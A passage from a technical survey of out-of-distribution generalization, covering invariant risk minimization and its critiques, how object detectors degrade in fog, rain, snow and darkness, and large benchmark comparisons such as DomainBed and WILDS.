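Matching P(Φ(X)|Y) across environments could in principle solve Colored MNIST too, because the digits and labels have the same frequencies in all three environments. When frequencies change, a feature can meet either this condition or the IRM condition and fail the other. If one environment had more nines, a good shape feature could fail the matching condition. If tanks made up 10% of a collection instead of half, the shape feature would be right 31% of the time when it reported "tank", instead of 80%, and would fail the IRM condition.

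### Equalising the risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, proposes a simpler signal. If a model relies on an unstable clue, its risk will usually differ between environments, so training should make the risks equal as well as low. The minimax version of the method, known as REx, minimises

max Σ_e a_e R_e[f], over weights a_e that add up to 1 and are each at least a_min

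With a_min = 0, the maximum is the risk in the worst training environment. Minimizing it would still select brightness for the tank detector, because brightness has error rates of 5% and 15%, while shape has 20% in both environments. With a_min = −1, the weights can be −1 and 2, and the score for brightness becomes 2 × 15% − 5% = 25%. This is the error rate it would have in a third collection where brightness matched the label only 75% of the time. Shape still scores 20%, so it is now selected. Another version adds the variance of the risks, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss.

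IRM and REx differ when only P(X) changes. Every representation that keeps the whole input is then already invariant, so IRM has nothing to correct, but REx still pushes a model to do better on the environment where it does worst. However, REx responds the same way to a poor fit and a hard problem. If one city has more distant pedestrians, whom nobody could identify reliably from the pixels, the risks can become equal only if the detector gets worse in the other city. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and expect IRM to do better in such cases.

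### How many environments are enough?

Both methods can reject a clue only if its link to the label varies in the training data. If brightness matched the label in 90% of each tank collection, neither method would reject it. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that in the extreme case of a single environment, IRM reduces to ordinary training.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the model is linear and the training environments are diverse enough. For d input variables and a representation of rank r (the number of independent features it keeps), they need more than

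d − r + d/r

environments. With ten inputs and five features, that is more than seven. They call the requirement pessimistic, because two environments were enough in their Colored MNIST experiment, and they couldn't prove a nonlinear version.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a classification model. Each label produces some features whose distribution is fixed and d_e others whose averages depend on the environment, all with Gaussian noise. The network receives a mixture of the two kinds as input. If the mixture is linear, then except in degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM objective is the desired predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments.

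With too few environments, a predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint while relying on unstable features. Suppose that images with and without tanks differ by 3 units in darkness and 1 unit in shadow length in the first collection, and by 1 and 3 in the second. Neither clue is stable, but their sum differs by 4 units in both collections. If the noise is the same for both clues in both collections, the sum also has the same relationship to the label. It therefore satisfies the constraint, and adding it to the stable features lowers the detector's loss. In a third collection, the sum would almost certainly differ by another amount. With more changing features there are more such combinations, and each new environment removes only one degree of freedom. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built entirely from changing features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the desired predictor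 in the training environments.

An image may have thousands of changing features, while a car maker may have data from only a dozen cities. But the count is based on the assumption that the features can change independently. If only the weather varied, and it moved all the features' averages along a single line, two environments would be enough in this linear model. Kamath and colleagues prove that when inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly in a precise sense, almost any two environments determine the invariant predictors. So the number of environments needed depends on how circumstances can change, which the training data can't fully reveal.

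### Failure in the nonlinear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a more worrying result for neural networks. They construct a representation that outputs only the stable features near the training environments but all the features everywhere else, where the final classifier uses them as an ordinarily trained one would.

On the training data, this model is almost indistinguishable from the desired one. As the number of changing features grows, the share of inputs on which the two differ shrinks exponentially, as does the IRM penalty, so detecting a difference would take exponentially many examples. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, the model uses every feature, including the changing ones, on nearly every input. If the changing features' relationship to the label has reversed strongly enough there, the model is wrong on more than about 97% of inputs.

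The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores well, but not that training finds it. A network would have to learn a sharp boundary around the environments it has seen, and the proof gives no reason to expect that gradient descent would lead it to do so. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. They also cite work by Ahuja, Wang and co-workers, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap substantially, because every combination of digit and colour occurs in each one. The objection seems much stronger for frames from a desert and a snowy coast.

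### The gap between the penalty and the aim

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault in IRM, which adding environments may not fix. IRM aims for the average label at each value of Φ(X) to be the same in every environment, but the penalty used in practice depends on only one number per environment, the slope. Errors at different values of Φ(X) can cancel out when the slope is computed.

Their example has the same form as the tank detector. Shape now matches the label 90% of the time, and brightness matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Each output below measures how strongly the predictor favors the answer that shape indicates, with 1 meaning certainty.

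| Detector | Output if clues agree | Output if clues disagree | Training losses | Loss if brightness matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Stated aim of IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero-slope condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The detector in the last row relies on brightness more than the one from ordinary training does, and it has the highest loss when the link reverses. Its slopes are still zero because its errors cancel exactly in each environment when weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the output. When the clues agree, its output of 0.96 is slightly too high, since the correct outputs are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two environments. When they disagree, its output of 0.29 is too low, since the correct outputs are 0.38 and 0.50. Adding training environments makes no difference if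 brightness matches the label more than 72% of the time in each of them.

All three detectors give the same yes-or-no answers here, because each follows shape. The error is in their confidence, which would matter in a car that brakes at a 5% chance of a pedestrian. Solving the same equations for other accuracies shows that this kind of symmetrical false solution exists only if shape is right more than about 85% of the time, so the original tank example has none.

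Kamath and colleagues trained real networks with 100 random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training, but the network that best minimised the training objective did notably worse in the test environment than always giving the same answer. On the version with the numbers above, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally well.

Sampling noise is another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took a case where the zero-slope condition gives the right predictor and changed the frequencies by at most half a percentage point, as finite sampling could. When they then enforced the condition exactly, they found only the constant predictor. A moderate λ can tolerate such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

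### Repairs and later theory

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) responded by changing the condition. It keeps the average feature given the label constant across environments, instead of the average label given the feature. This is a weaker form of the class-by-class matching used in domain adaptation. On one version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training had a test loss of 0.73 and a predictor that ignored colour had 0.24. IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 when its constraint was a simple penalty, the same as always predicting 50%, and 0.47 with a more careful optimiser. The new condition reached 0.29 with that same optimiser. On another version its lead was smaller, at 0.64 against 0.69. Some of IRM's poor results therefore come from the optimisation, but better optimisation didn't close the gap.

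More recent work has mostly confirmed the criticisms. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and overfits when environments are few. It proposes extending the penalty to artificial variations of the training distributions. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, over-invariance, in which the penalty removes stable features. For example, a detector might learn to recognise legs but ignore arms, then fail when a parked car hides the legs. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) still describes the problem as "doubly underspecified", because engineers have only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each.

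The choice of environments therefore matters at least as much as the choice of penalty. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM for text, varies the strength of the misleading clues between training sets, which is possible because the researchers know what the clues are. A car maker that suspects its model is misled by the weather could do the same if it kept a weather log, by grouping its frames so that the correlation between rain and pedestrians differs between groups. Without a log, it would have to group the frames by city or date, or infer the environments from the data.

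## Object detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness, 2018 to 2026

Some driving datasets record the weather, so researchers can train a detector on clear days and then test it in fog or at night. They report drops in the detector's score ranging from almost nothing to more than half. Much of that spread comes from how they set up the test.

### How to score a detector

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds and gives each box a class, such as "person", and a confidence score. Researchers score these boxes by comparing them with boxes drawn by people. They measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detector's box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human-drawn box that no higher-confidence detection has already matched.

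Now sort the boxes by confidence and go down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = Σ_n (recall_n − recall_{n−1}) · precision_n

Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth boxes are right and the other two are wrong. Precision at the three right boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4. Each adds 1/4 to recall, and the missed pedestrian adds nothing, so average precision (AP) is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 69%. Most benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve slightly before calculating AP. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

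Some benchmarks also average over stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95, which gives the same detector a much lower score. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable, and the change within one study is the useful figure.

### Lost information or missing training

Bad weather can hurt a detector in two ways. The camera may receive less information about the scene, or the information may arrive but the model never learned to use it. A standard formula for fog shows both:

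foggy pixel = t · clear pixel + (1 − t) · fog colour, where t = exp(−β · distance)

β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, t is 0.37 at 50 metres, 0.14 at 100 metres and 0.02 at 200 metres. Take a pedestrian whose coat differs from the wall just behind by 50 of the camera's 256 grey levels on a clear day. In this fog, the difference is 18 levels at 50 metres, 7 at 100 metres and less than one at 200 metres. The farthest pedestrian disappears when the camera rounds to whole levels, and no training can help. The nearest is still in the image, so a detector that misses them has a training problem.

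To tell the two apart, researchers train a second model on labelled images of the bad weather itself. The literature calls it an oracle. The loss then splits into two parts:

clear score − bad-weather score = (oracle score − bad-weather score) + (clear score − oracle score)

The first bracket is the part that training recovers, so the images must have contained the necessary information. The second is the part that remains, either because the images no longer contain that information or because the oracle had too few examples or harder scenes.

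Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) provide the best data for this comparison in *ACDC*, a set of 4,006 images they collected while driving around Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The score, mIoU, applies the overlap measure used for boxes to regions and averages it over 19 classes. They tested a network called HRNet, trained either on ACDC or on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken mostly in clear weather.

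| HRNet trained on | Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 80.4 | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC | – | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

Training HRNet on bad-weather images recovers 39.7 of the 45.1 points lost, though a 15-point loss remains at night. The model can also stay accurate in clear weather. When trained on both datasets, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes (clear weather) and 74.8 on ACDC (bad weather). DeepLabv2, an older network, recovered about 17 of 27 points.

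Weather doesn't account for all of this recovery. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a third network, DeepLabv3+, on one condition at a time. Training on daytime fog raised its score at night from 25.0 to 40.7, nearly half of the gain from training on night images. It can't have learned what darkness looks like from daytime fog. It may have learned to rely less on the sharp textures of clear-weather images, but it may also have adapted to the ACDC camera. The matched clear-weather images of the same routes could settle this, but only the bad-weather images have labels.

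The labels also provide direct evidence of lost information. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in each image, then used the video and a clear image of the same place to label regions they had been unable to recognise. DeepLabv3+'s score rises by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but only 1.5 in rain or snow, if abstaining on exactly those regions counts as correct. Darkness hides the most information, which is consistent with the gap that remains after training.

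### Alignment on simulated fog

Labelling one ACDC image took 3.3 hours on average, which is a strong incentive to adapt without labels. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) applied adversarial alignment to detectors. Faster R-CNN computes a grid of features for the whole image, proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Chen and colleagues added a domain classifier at two points in this process, each with the gradient reversal that Ganin and colleagues had used.

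The image-level classifier examines every position in the feature grid and guesses whether that patch came from the source or the target. It is meant to remove global differences such as lighting. The instance-level classifier does the same for the features of each proposed region, to remove differences in how individual objects look. A consistency term penalises disagreement between the two, measured as the gap between a region's domain score and the average over all patches of its image. The total loss is

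L = L_detection + 0.1 · (L_image + L_instance + L_consistency)

and the added parts come off after training, so the detector in use is an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

They trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled images from Foggy Cityscapes, which applies simulated fog to the same photographs.

| Alignment | mAP in simulated fog | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| Image level | 25.7 | 22.9 |
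| Instance level | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Both | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| Both, with consistency | 27.6 | 25.0 |

Either level alone gives most of the improvement. A detector trained on labelled foggy images reached 40.3 in *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018), so alignment gave perhaps two fifths of the improvement that labels would. That estimate is rough because the two papers trained their detectors differently.

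The choice of baseline matters a lot. In *Cross Domain Object Detection by Target-Perceived Dual Branch Distillation* (2022), a detector with a newer backbone (the part of the network that computes features) scored about 28 in the same fog without adaptation, slightly more than Chen and colleagues' adapted detector. Training on labelled foggy images raised the score to 47.4. Since the clear and foggy images show the same streets, the 19-point gap comes entirely from the lack of training on fog. A later rerun of the alignment method also scored higher than the original, reaching about 40, judging by the gains reported in *DSD-DA* (2023).

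*Align and Distill* (2024) reports that in many of the later comparisons, the adaptation methods used strong image augmentation and averaged the network's weights over training, while the baselines did neither, although neither technique needs target data. Adding both to the unadapted detector raised its score on Foggy Cityscapes by 7.2 points, and adding them to the oracle raised its score by 2.6. Much of the progress credited to adaptation therefore came from better ordinary training.

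### Changing the training images

Augmentation can help even when it doesn't include weather. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested detectors on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each. On Cityscapes, the average score of a Faster R-CNN across the stricter overlap thresholds fell from 36.4 to 12.2. The amount of pixel change was a poor guide to how much performance fell. Fog changes every pixel but leaves local structure intact, and it reduced performance less than impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels.

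They addressed this by repainting each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture is then no longer correlated with particular objects, so the detector has to use shape. This is much the same idea as tossing a coin to decide when to photograph the tanks, but it is done after the photographs are taken. They tested it on Foggy Cityscapes too.

| Training images | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
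|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

With both kinds of image, the detector regained 7.5 of the 17.7 points lost in the densest fog, even though its training included no fog, and it performed almost as well as before in clear weather. So at least that much of the loss came from relying on the wrong features.

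The gains on real photographs were smaller. Michaelis and colleagues used BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos with weather labels. A detector trained on clear images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads, so the small loss in rain is weak evidence that the detector copes with rainfall. Another detector, trained on daytime images, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images to the training data raised the night score to 22.5 and the snow score to 24.2.

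### What simulated fog leaves out

The usual simulation takes a clear photograph, estimates how far away each pixel is, and applies the fog formula with one density and one fog colour for the whole image. Real fog is patchy, leaves droplets on the glass, and spreads the light of headlamps into a glow. The simulated scene also keeps the clear day's dry road, unlit headlamps and number of pedestrians, all of which can differ in real fog. The formula can be inverted wherever t isn't too small, so simulated fog removes less information than real fog seen through a noisy camera.

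A network trained on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6 on ACDC's images of real fog. Five networks trained on ordinary Cityscapes scored between 33.5 and 46.4, so simulated fog gave no visible advantage over the best of them. A method that added real fog images from Zurich reached 51.2.

Simulation also makes alignment look more effective than it is. *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment* points out that every foggy image has a clear original, so a correct matching between source and target exists. Objects are therefore equally common in both, which rules out the errors that unequal label proportions force on an aligned detector. Adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M was easy for the same reason.

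Sakaridis and colleagues ran eight adaptation methods from Cityscapes to the real weather in ACDC, all with the same kind of network.

| DeepLabv2 network | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.0 |
| Four methods based on adversarial alignment | 32.7 to 39.0 |
| Best of the eight (FDA) | 45.7 |
| Trained on 100 labelled ACDC images | 47.1 |
| Trained on all 1,600 labelled ACDC images | 55.3 |

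Three of the four alignment methods made the network worse. The fourth, FDA, uses a Fourier transform to make the source photographs resemble the target ones, so it is closer to weather augmentation than the others are. Using a hundred labelled images still worked better than FDA.

In snow, all four alignment methods made the network much worse at recognising sky. It scored 49.9 on sky without adaptation and between 0.9 and 11.2 after alignment. Training on labelled snow images gave a score of 95.1, so the images contained enough information to identify sky. Perhaps the aligned networks matched white sky to something else that is pale in Cityscapes, since a domain classifier checks only whether the features look alike overall. Sakaridis and colleagues don't test this, but Zhao and colleagues' reversed-label example shows that alignment can produce this kind of mismatch.

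(The eight methods ran with settings chosen for adapting from computer-game images to real ones. Better settings might have helped, though an engineer without target labels would have trouble finding them.)

### When the traffic changes with the weather

Other conditions change with the weather. Snow comes in winter, fog forms in certain valleys and at certain hours, and people change their plans. Sakaridis and colleagues controlled for place by driving each route again in clear weather. They also argue that Switzerland, where they drove, is close enough to the cities in Cityscapes for geography not to matter. But they mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so its position also varied with the weather.

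The traffic differs far more. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. The scores below are for YOLO11m, which did best in clear weather. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least 0.5. The numbers of people and trucks per image are calculated from the paper's totals.

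| Test images | People per image | Trucks per image | mAP, four classes | AP for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (BDD100K) | 1.19 | 0.62 | 68.2 | 63.9 |
| Fog | 0.49 | 0.82 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.33 | 51.7 | 48.8 |
| Snow | 1.57 | 0.35 | 51.6 | 57.5 |
| Night | 1.70 | 0.05 | 31.7 | 41.8 |

The detector's mAP barely changes in fog but falls by more than half in darkness. The other four detectors show the same pattern, losing 0 to 3% in fog and 50 to 63% at night. But trucks count for a quarter of the average, and all the night images together contained only 22 trucks.

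AP falls when objects become rarer, even if the detector works exactly as before. Suppose a detector finds half of all trucks and raises one false alarm in every ten images, whatever the conditions. In the clear images, it produces 0.31 correct boxes and 0.1 false ones per image, a precision of 76%. At night, trucks are rarer, so it produces only 0.023 correct boxes to the same 0.1 false ones, and precision falls to 18%. This drop comes entirely from label shift, which probably explains some of the 91% drop that Mahin and colleagues report for trucks.

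The figures for people are more trustworthy, because people were more common in the night images than in the clear ones. AP for people fell by about a third at night and a tenth in fog. At its usual threshold, the detector missed many more people at night, with recall falling from 55% to 36%, but the boxes it drew were about as reliable, with precision falling only from 75% to 74%.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in environment. That seems too strong, since the country, the cameras and the traffic also changed. Their rain set has 1,661 images, more than the 1,000 that Sakaridis and colleagues selected, so it may include other images. Without a detector trained on ACDC, they also can't tell whether the losses come from information missing from the images or from a lack of training on such conditions.

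Real fog lowered these detectors' scores only a little, though it halved HRNet's. One reason is that detectors don't have to find buildings or sky. In fog, DeepLabv2 trained on Cityscapes scored 65.0 for cars but only 26.8 for buildings and 31.3 for sky. The more varied footage in BDD100K may also have helped the detectors.

### One detector per weather, or one for all

If engineers can recognise the weather, they could train a separate detector for each kind. Simulation lets them test this while controlling the place and the traffic. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used a drone simulator to photograph a city from above and built six training sets of 1,000 images each: one without weather effects and one each dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling maple leaves. They trained the same type of detector on each set, then tested all six detectors on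 three sets of 1,000 images with several effects at once. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall at a single confidence threshold.

| Detector trained on | Its own conditions | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 | Mixture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weather effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| One dominant effect (five detectors) | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.57 |

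Detectors trained on any kind of weather did much better than those trained on none, and the kind made surprisingly little difference. This may be because Ngu and colleagues set one effect high in each weather set but kept the others at low values, so all five specialists had seen some of every effect. On the second mixture, even the specialists found only about a quarter of the objects. Nobody trained a detector on the mixtures, so it isn't clear whether the other objects were invisible or just unfamiliar to the detectors.

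On ACDC, a single network trained on all four conditions beat a set of specialists (75.0 to 70.9 for HRNet), even when each image went to the specialist for its condition. The general network had 1,600 training images and each specialist had only 400, which may fully explain the difference. *C2FXNet* (2026) is designed to combine the advantages of both approaches in a single detector with several "scene experts". It uses text descriptions to adapt to the weather, first for the whole scene and then region by region. This is more practical for a car than switching models, because conditions such as rain at dusk don't belong to one category.

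### Large pretrained vision models

The strongest recent results come from a benchmark that trains detectors on clear daytime images and tests them in four other conditions: clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and fog by day. The rain and some of the fog are rendered, so only the clear nights fully test real conditions. *GIFT* (2026) reports 58.3 mAP in fog, 65.9 in rain at dusk and 49.9 in rain at night. The 16-point gap between the two rain scores suggests that darkness is still the harder problem. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) reports 28.1 in rain at night with one of its detectors. The same method reached 50.2 on clear nights when built on GLIP, a model pretrained on images and text.

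Much of the recent gain seems to come from such pretraining. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) builds on DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. In rain at night, its detector scores 69.5 for cars and 59.6 for trucks, 33 and 40 points above an earlier method. *VFM4SDG* (2026) also uses features from a large pretrained model and improves most in rain at night. It attributes the losses under severe shift mainly to missed objects, which agrees with the recall figures for people above. *DINOv3* (2025), which does no specific work on weather, reports that a small detector on top of a frozen backbone of seven billion parameters leads on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and leads by more on COCO-O, which tests detectors under natural shifts.

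These scores do not prove that a detector can learn about night from clear days. The pretraining images very likely included plenty of rain and darkness, so the detector had already learned about bad weather, though without bounding boxes. That is fine for an engineer, but it invalidates the scores as a test of whether a method finds stable features.

A backbone of that size is also too slow for most cars. *RT-SDGOD* (2026) instead uses a smaller network designed for speed, and reports an average of 54.4 over the five conditions, with a gain of 5.5 points over its own baseline in rain at night. Another approach is to use a large model to label training images for a smaller one. In *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025), a detector on a frozen DINOv2 backbone learns from source labels and then labels the target images for a smaller student.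 These labels worked better than the usual ones, which come from a running average of the student itself, particularly on BDD100K. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) applies a similar idea to real driving images from 25 combinations of route, weather and lighting. The large model SAM3 labels the images offline, and a standard small detector, YOLOv8, improves substantially after training on them. The danger is that any pedestrian the large model misses gets labelled as background.

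### Restoration, correction during use and other sensors

An alternative is to clean the image first and leave the detector alone. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing rain from traffic footage improved recognition, but they note that each such method handles only one kind of damage. There is also a limit in principle. If g is the cleaning step and I measures shared information, then

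I(g(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

so cleaning can't bring back a pedestrian who left no trace in the pixels. It can make a faint one look more like the training images, which is a cure for missing training. A restorer trained on many streets can also fill in what is usually there, but a plausible street without the pedestrian is worse than a grey blur.

Correcting a detector during use has a similar limit. Ngu and colleagues learned rules that flag likely errors, for example when a pedestrian's box overlaps a vehicle's, and discarded the flagged boxes. For the detector trained without weather, precision on the second mixture rose from 0.16 to 0.54, but recall fell from 0.14 to 0.13, so the detector still missed 87% of the objects. If missed objects are the main failure in bad weather, rules that only delete boxes address the smaller problem. Updating the network on the images it processes during use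 could in principle recover some of those objects, but it would have to work without labels, like the alignment methods that failed on snow.

Only another sensor supplies information the camera never received. Radar, for instance, passes through fog that blocks visible light, although it gives a much coarser picture. Extra sensors are therefore the natural remedy for the part of the loss that training can't recover, such as the 15 points at night.

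In October 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's driver assistance system, FSD. The investigation, since upgraded to an engineering analysis, covers about 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to a statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2026), in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. The complaint is therefore that FSD failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, which NHTSA (2026) still called a "potential failure" in a July 2026 letter. This does not establish that FSD's training data contained too little fog.

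The regulator also describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, in a passage quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, which adds that earlier versions used radar too. Determining whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes would require comparing the same car on the same foggy roads with the radar on and off.

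## Large comparisons of the remedies, 2020 to 2026

Weak baselines made some of the methods for fog look better than they were. The same problem had arisen earlier in domain generalization, where a model trains on several labelled environments and must work in a new one without any data from it. Researchers tested each new method with their own choice of network, datasets and tuning, any of which could explain a better score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods with ordinary training under identical conditions, using software called DomainBed.

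### Choosing a model without target labels

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each method on all but one environment and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until every environment had been left out once. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method for each left-out environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

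An engineer then has to pick one of the 20 networks, but can't choose by target accuracy without target labels. One option is to choose by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. Another is to hold out each training environment in turn and choose the settings that do best on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried both, along with an "oracle" that chooses by accuracy in the hidden environment. They don't consider the oracle a valid way to test a method, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy could improve with better selection.

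The choice of rule matters a great deal in the tank example. Brightness matches the label 95% of the time in one training collection and 85% in the other, while shape matches it 80% of the time in both. A brightness detector therefore averages 90% on held-out images from the two collections, and also when it is trained on one and tested on the other. Even if invariant risk minimization (IRM) produced a good shape detector among its 20 networks, either rule that uses only source data would reject it because it would score only about 80%.

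| Method | Held-out training images | Held-out training environment | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Adversarial training within each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

These are average accuracies over the seven datasets. Under any one rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point. Ordinary training also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that these might improve some of the other methods too.

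Colored MNIST is an exception to the averages, because IRM beat ordinary training there, though only when target labels were used to choose the settings (the oracle). IRM then scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When held-out training images were used instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. On the other six datasets, the oracle averages work out to about 69% for IRM and 71% for ordinary training. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels.

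(The 52% has a simple explanation. If the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours, a network that follows colour is right 10% of the time. If it is one of the others, the reversed environment is in the training data, colour matches the label in only about half the pooled images, and the network follows shape, which is right at most 75% of the time. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53. Mixing in one environment with a reversed link did the job that the IRM penalty was supposed to do.)

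Later results are mostly consistent with DomainBed's. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the comparison with a frozen backbone, so that only the training objective differs. Ordinary training and IRM both score 62.2% on PACS, and they are within half a point of each other on two other datasets. The paper reports gains of two to four points for its own method, but DomainBed's results are a good reason not to rely on those gains until someone else has tuned the baselines. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

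*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules don't address pretrained weights, which may leak information about the supposedly unseen environment. A network pretrained on a million varied photographs may already have seen images like those in the test environment.

### Real shifts in WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted their own datasets, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few, and they suggested hospitals and cities as better tests. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets of that kind. It describes source and target as different mixtures of environments, as in the mixture formula for a hidden variable, except that the variable is recorded. In some of the datasets, the target environments are new. In others, they also occur in the source but with different weights, and the score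 is the accuracy in the worst environment.

Koh and colleagues argue that the effect of the shift on the target score should be measured by keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, so a detector of wheat heads might do badly in a new region even if it had trained there. Where they had enough labels, they trained a second model partly on target data, much like the oracle detectors for fog. For the hospital data below, they instead compared the target score with the score on held-out images from the training hospitals, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

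| What changes | Without the shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wildlife cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| New hospital (tumour detection) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Later satellite images, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Online comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

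Scores can be compared only within a row, because the measures differ between rows. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group. Of the ten datasets, the remedies clearly beat ordinary training on the online comments, and CORAL slightly beat it on the wildlife cameras. The hospital scores vary by six to eight points between training runs, so the order of the methods there is doubtful.

In the online comments dataset, unlike the others, every test group also occurs in the training data. The task is to spot toxic comments, and one group might be the non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion. Group DRO gained by giving more weight to groups on which the model does badly. CORAL and IRM gained for much the same reason, since the implementation trained them on extra examples from the rare groups. This suggests that the gains came from the weighting rather than the invariance.

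WILDS and DomainBed differ on whether to choose a model's settings using the training environments or a held-out set of different ones. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that the held-out set worked as well as the training environments, or better. They suggest that the number of environments explains the difference. WILDS has images from 323 wildlife cameras, so performance on held-out cameras is a fair guide to performance on new ones. DomainBed's datasets have only a few environments, such as sketches and photographs, and a network's performance on one is little help in predicting its performance on another.

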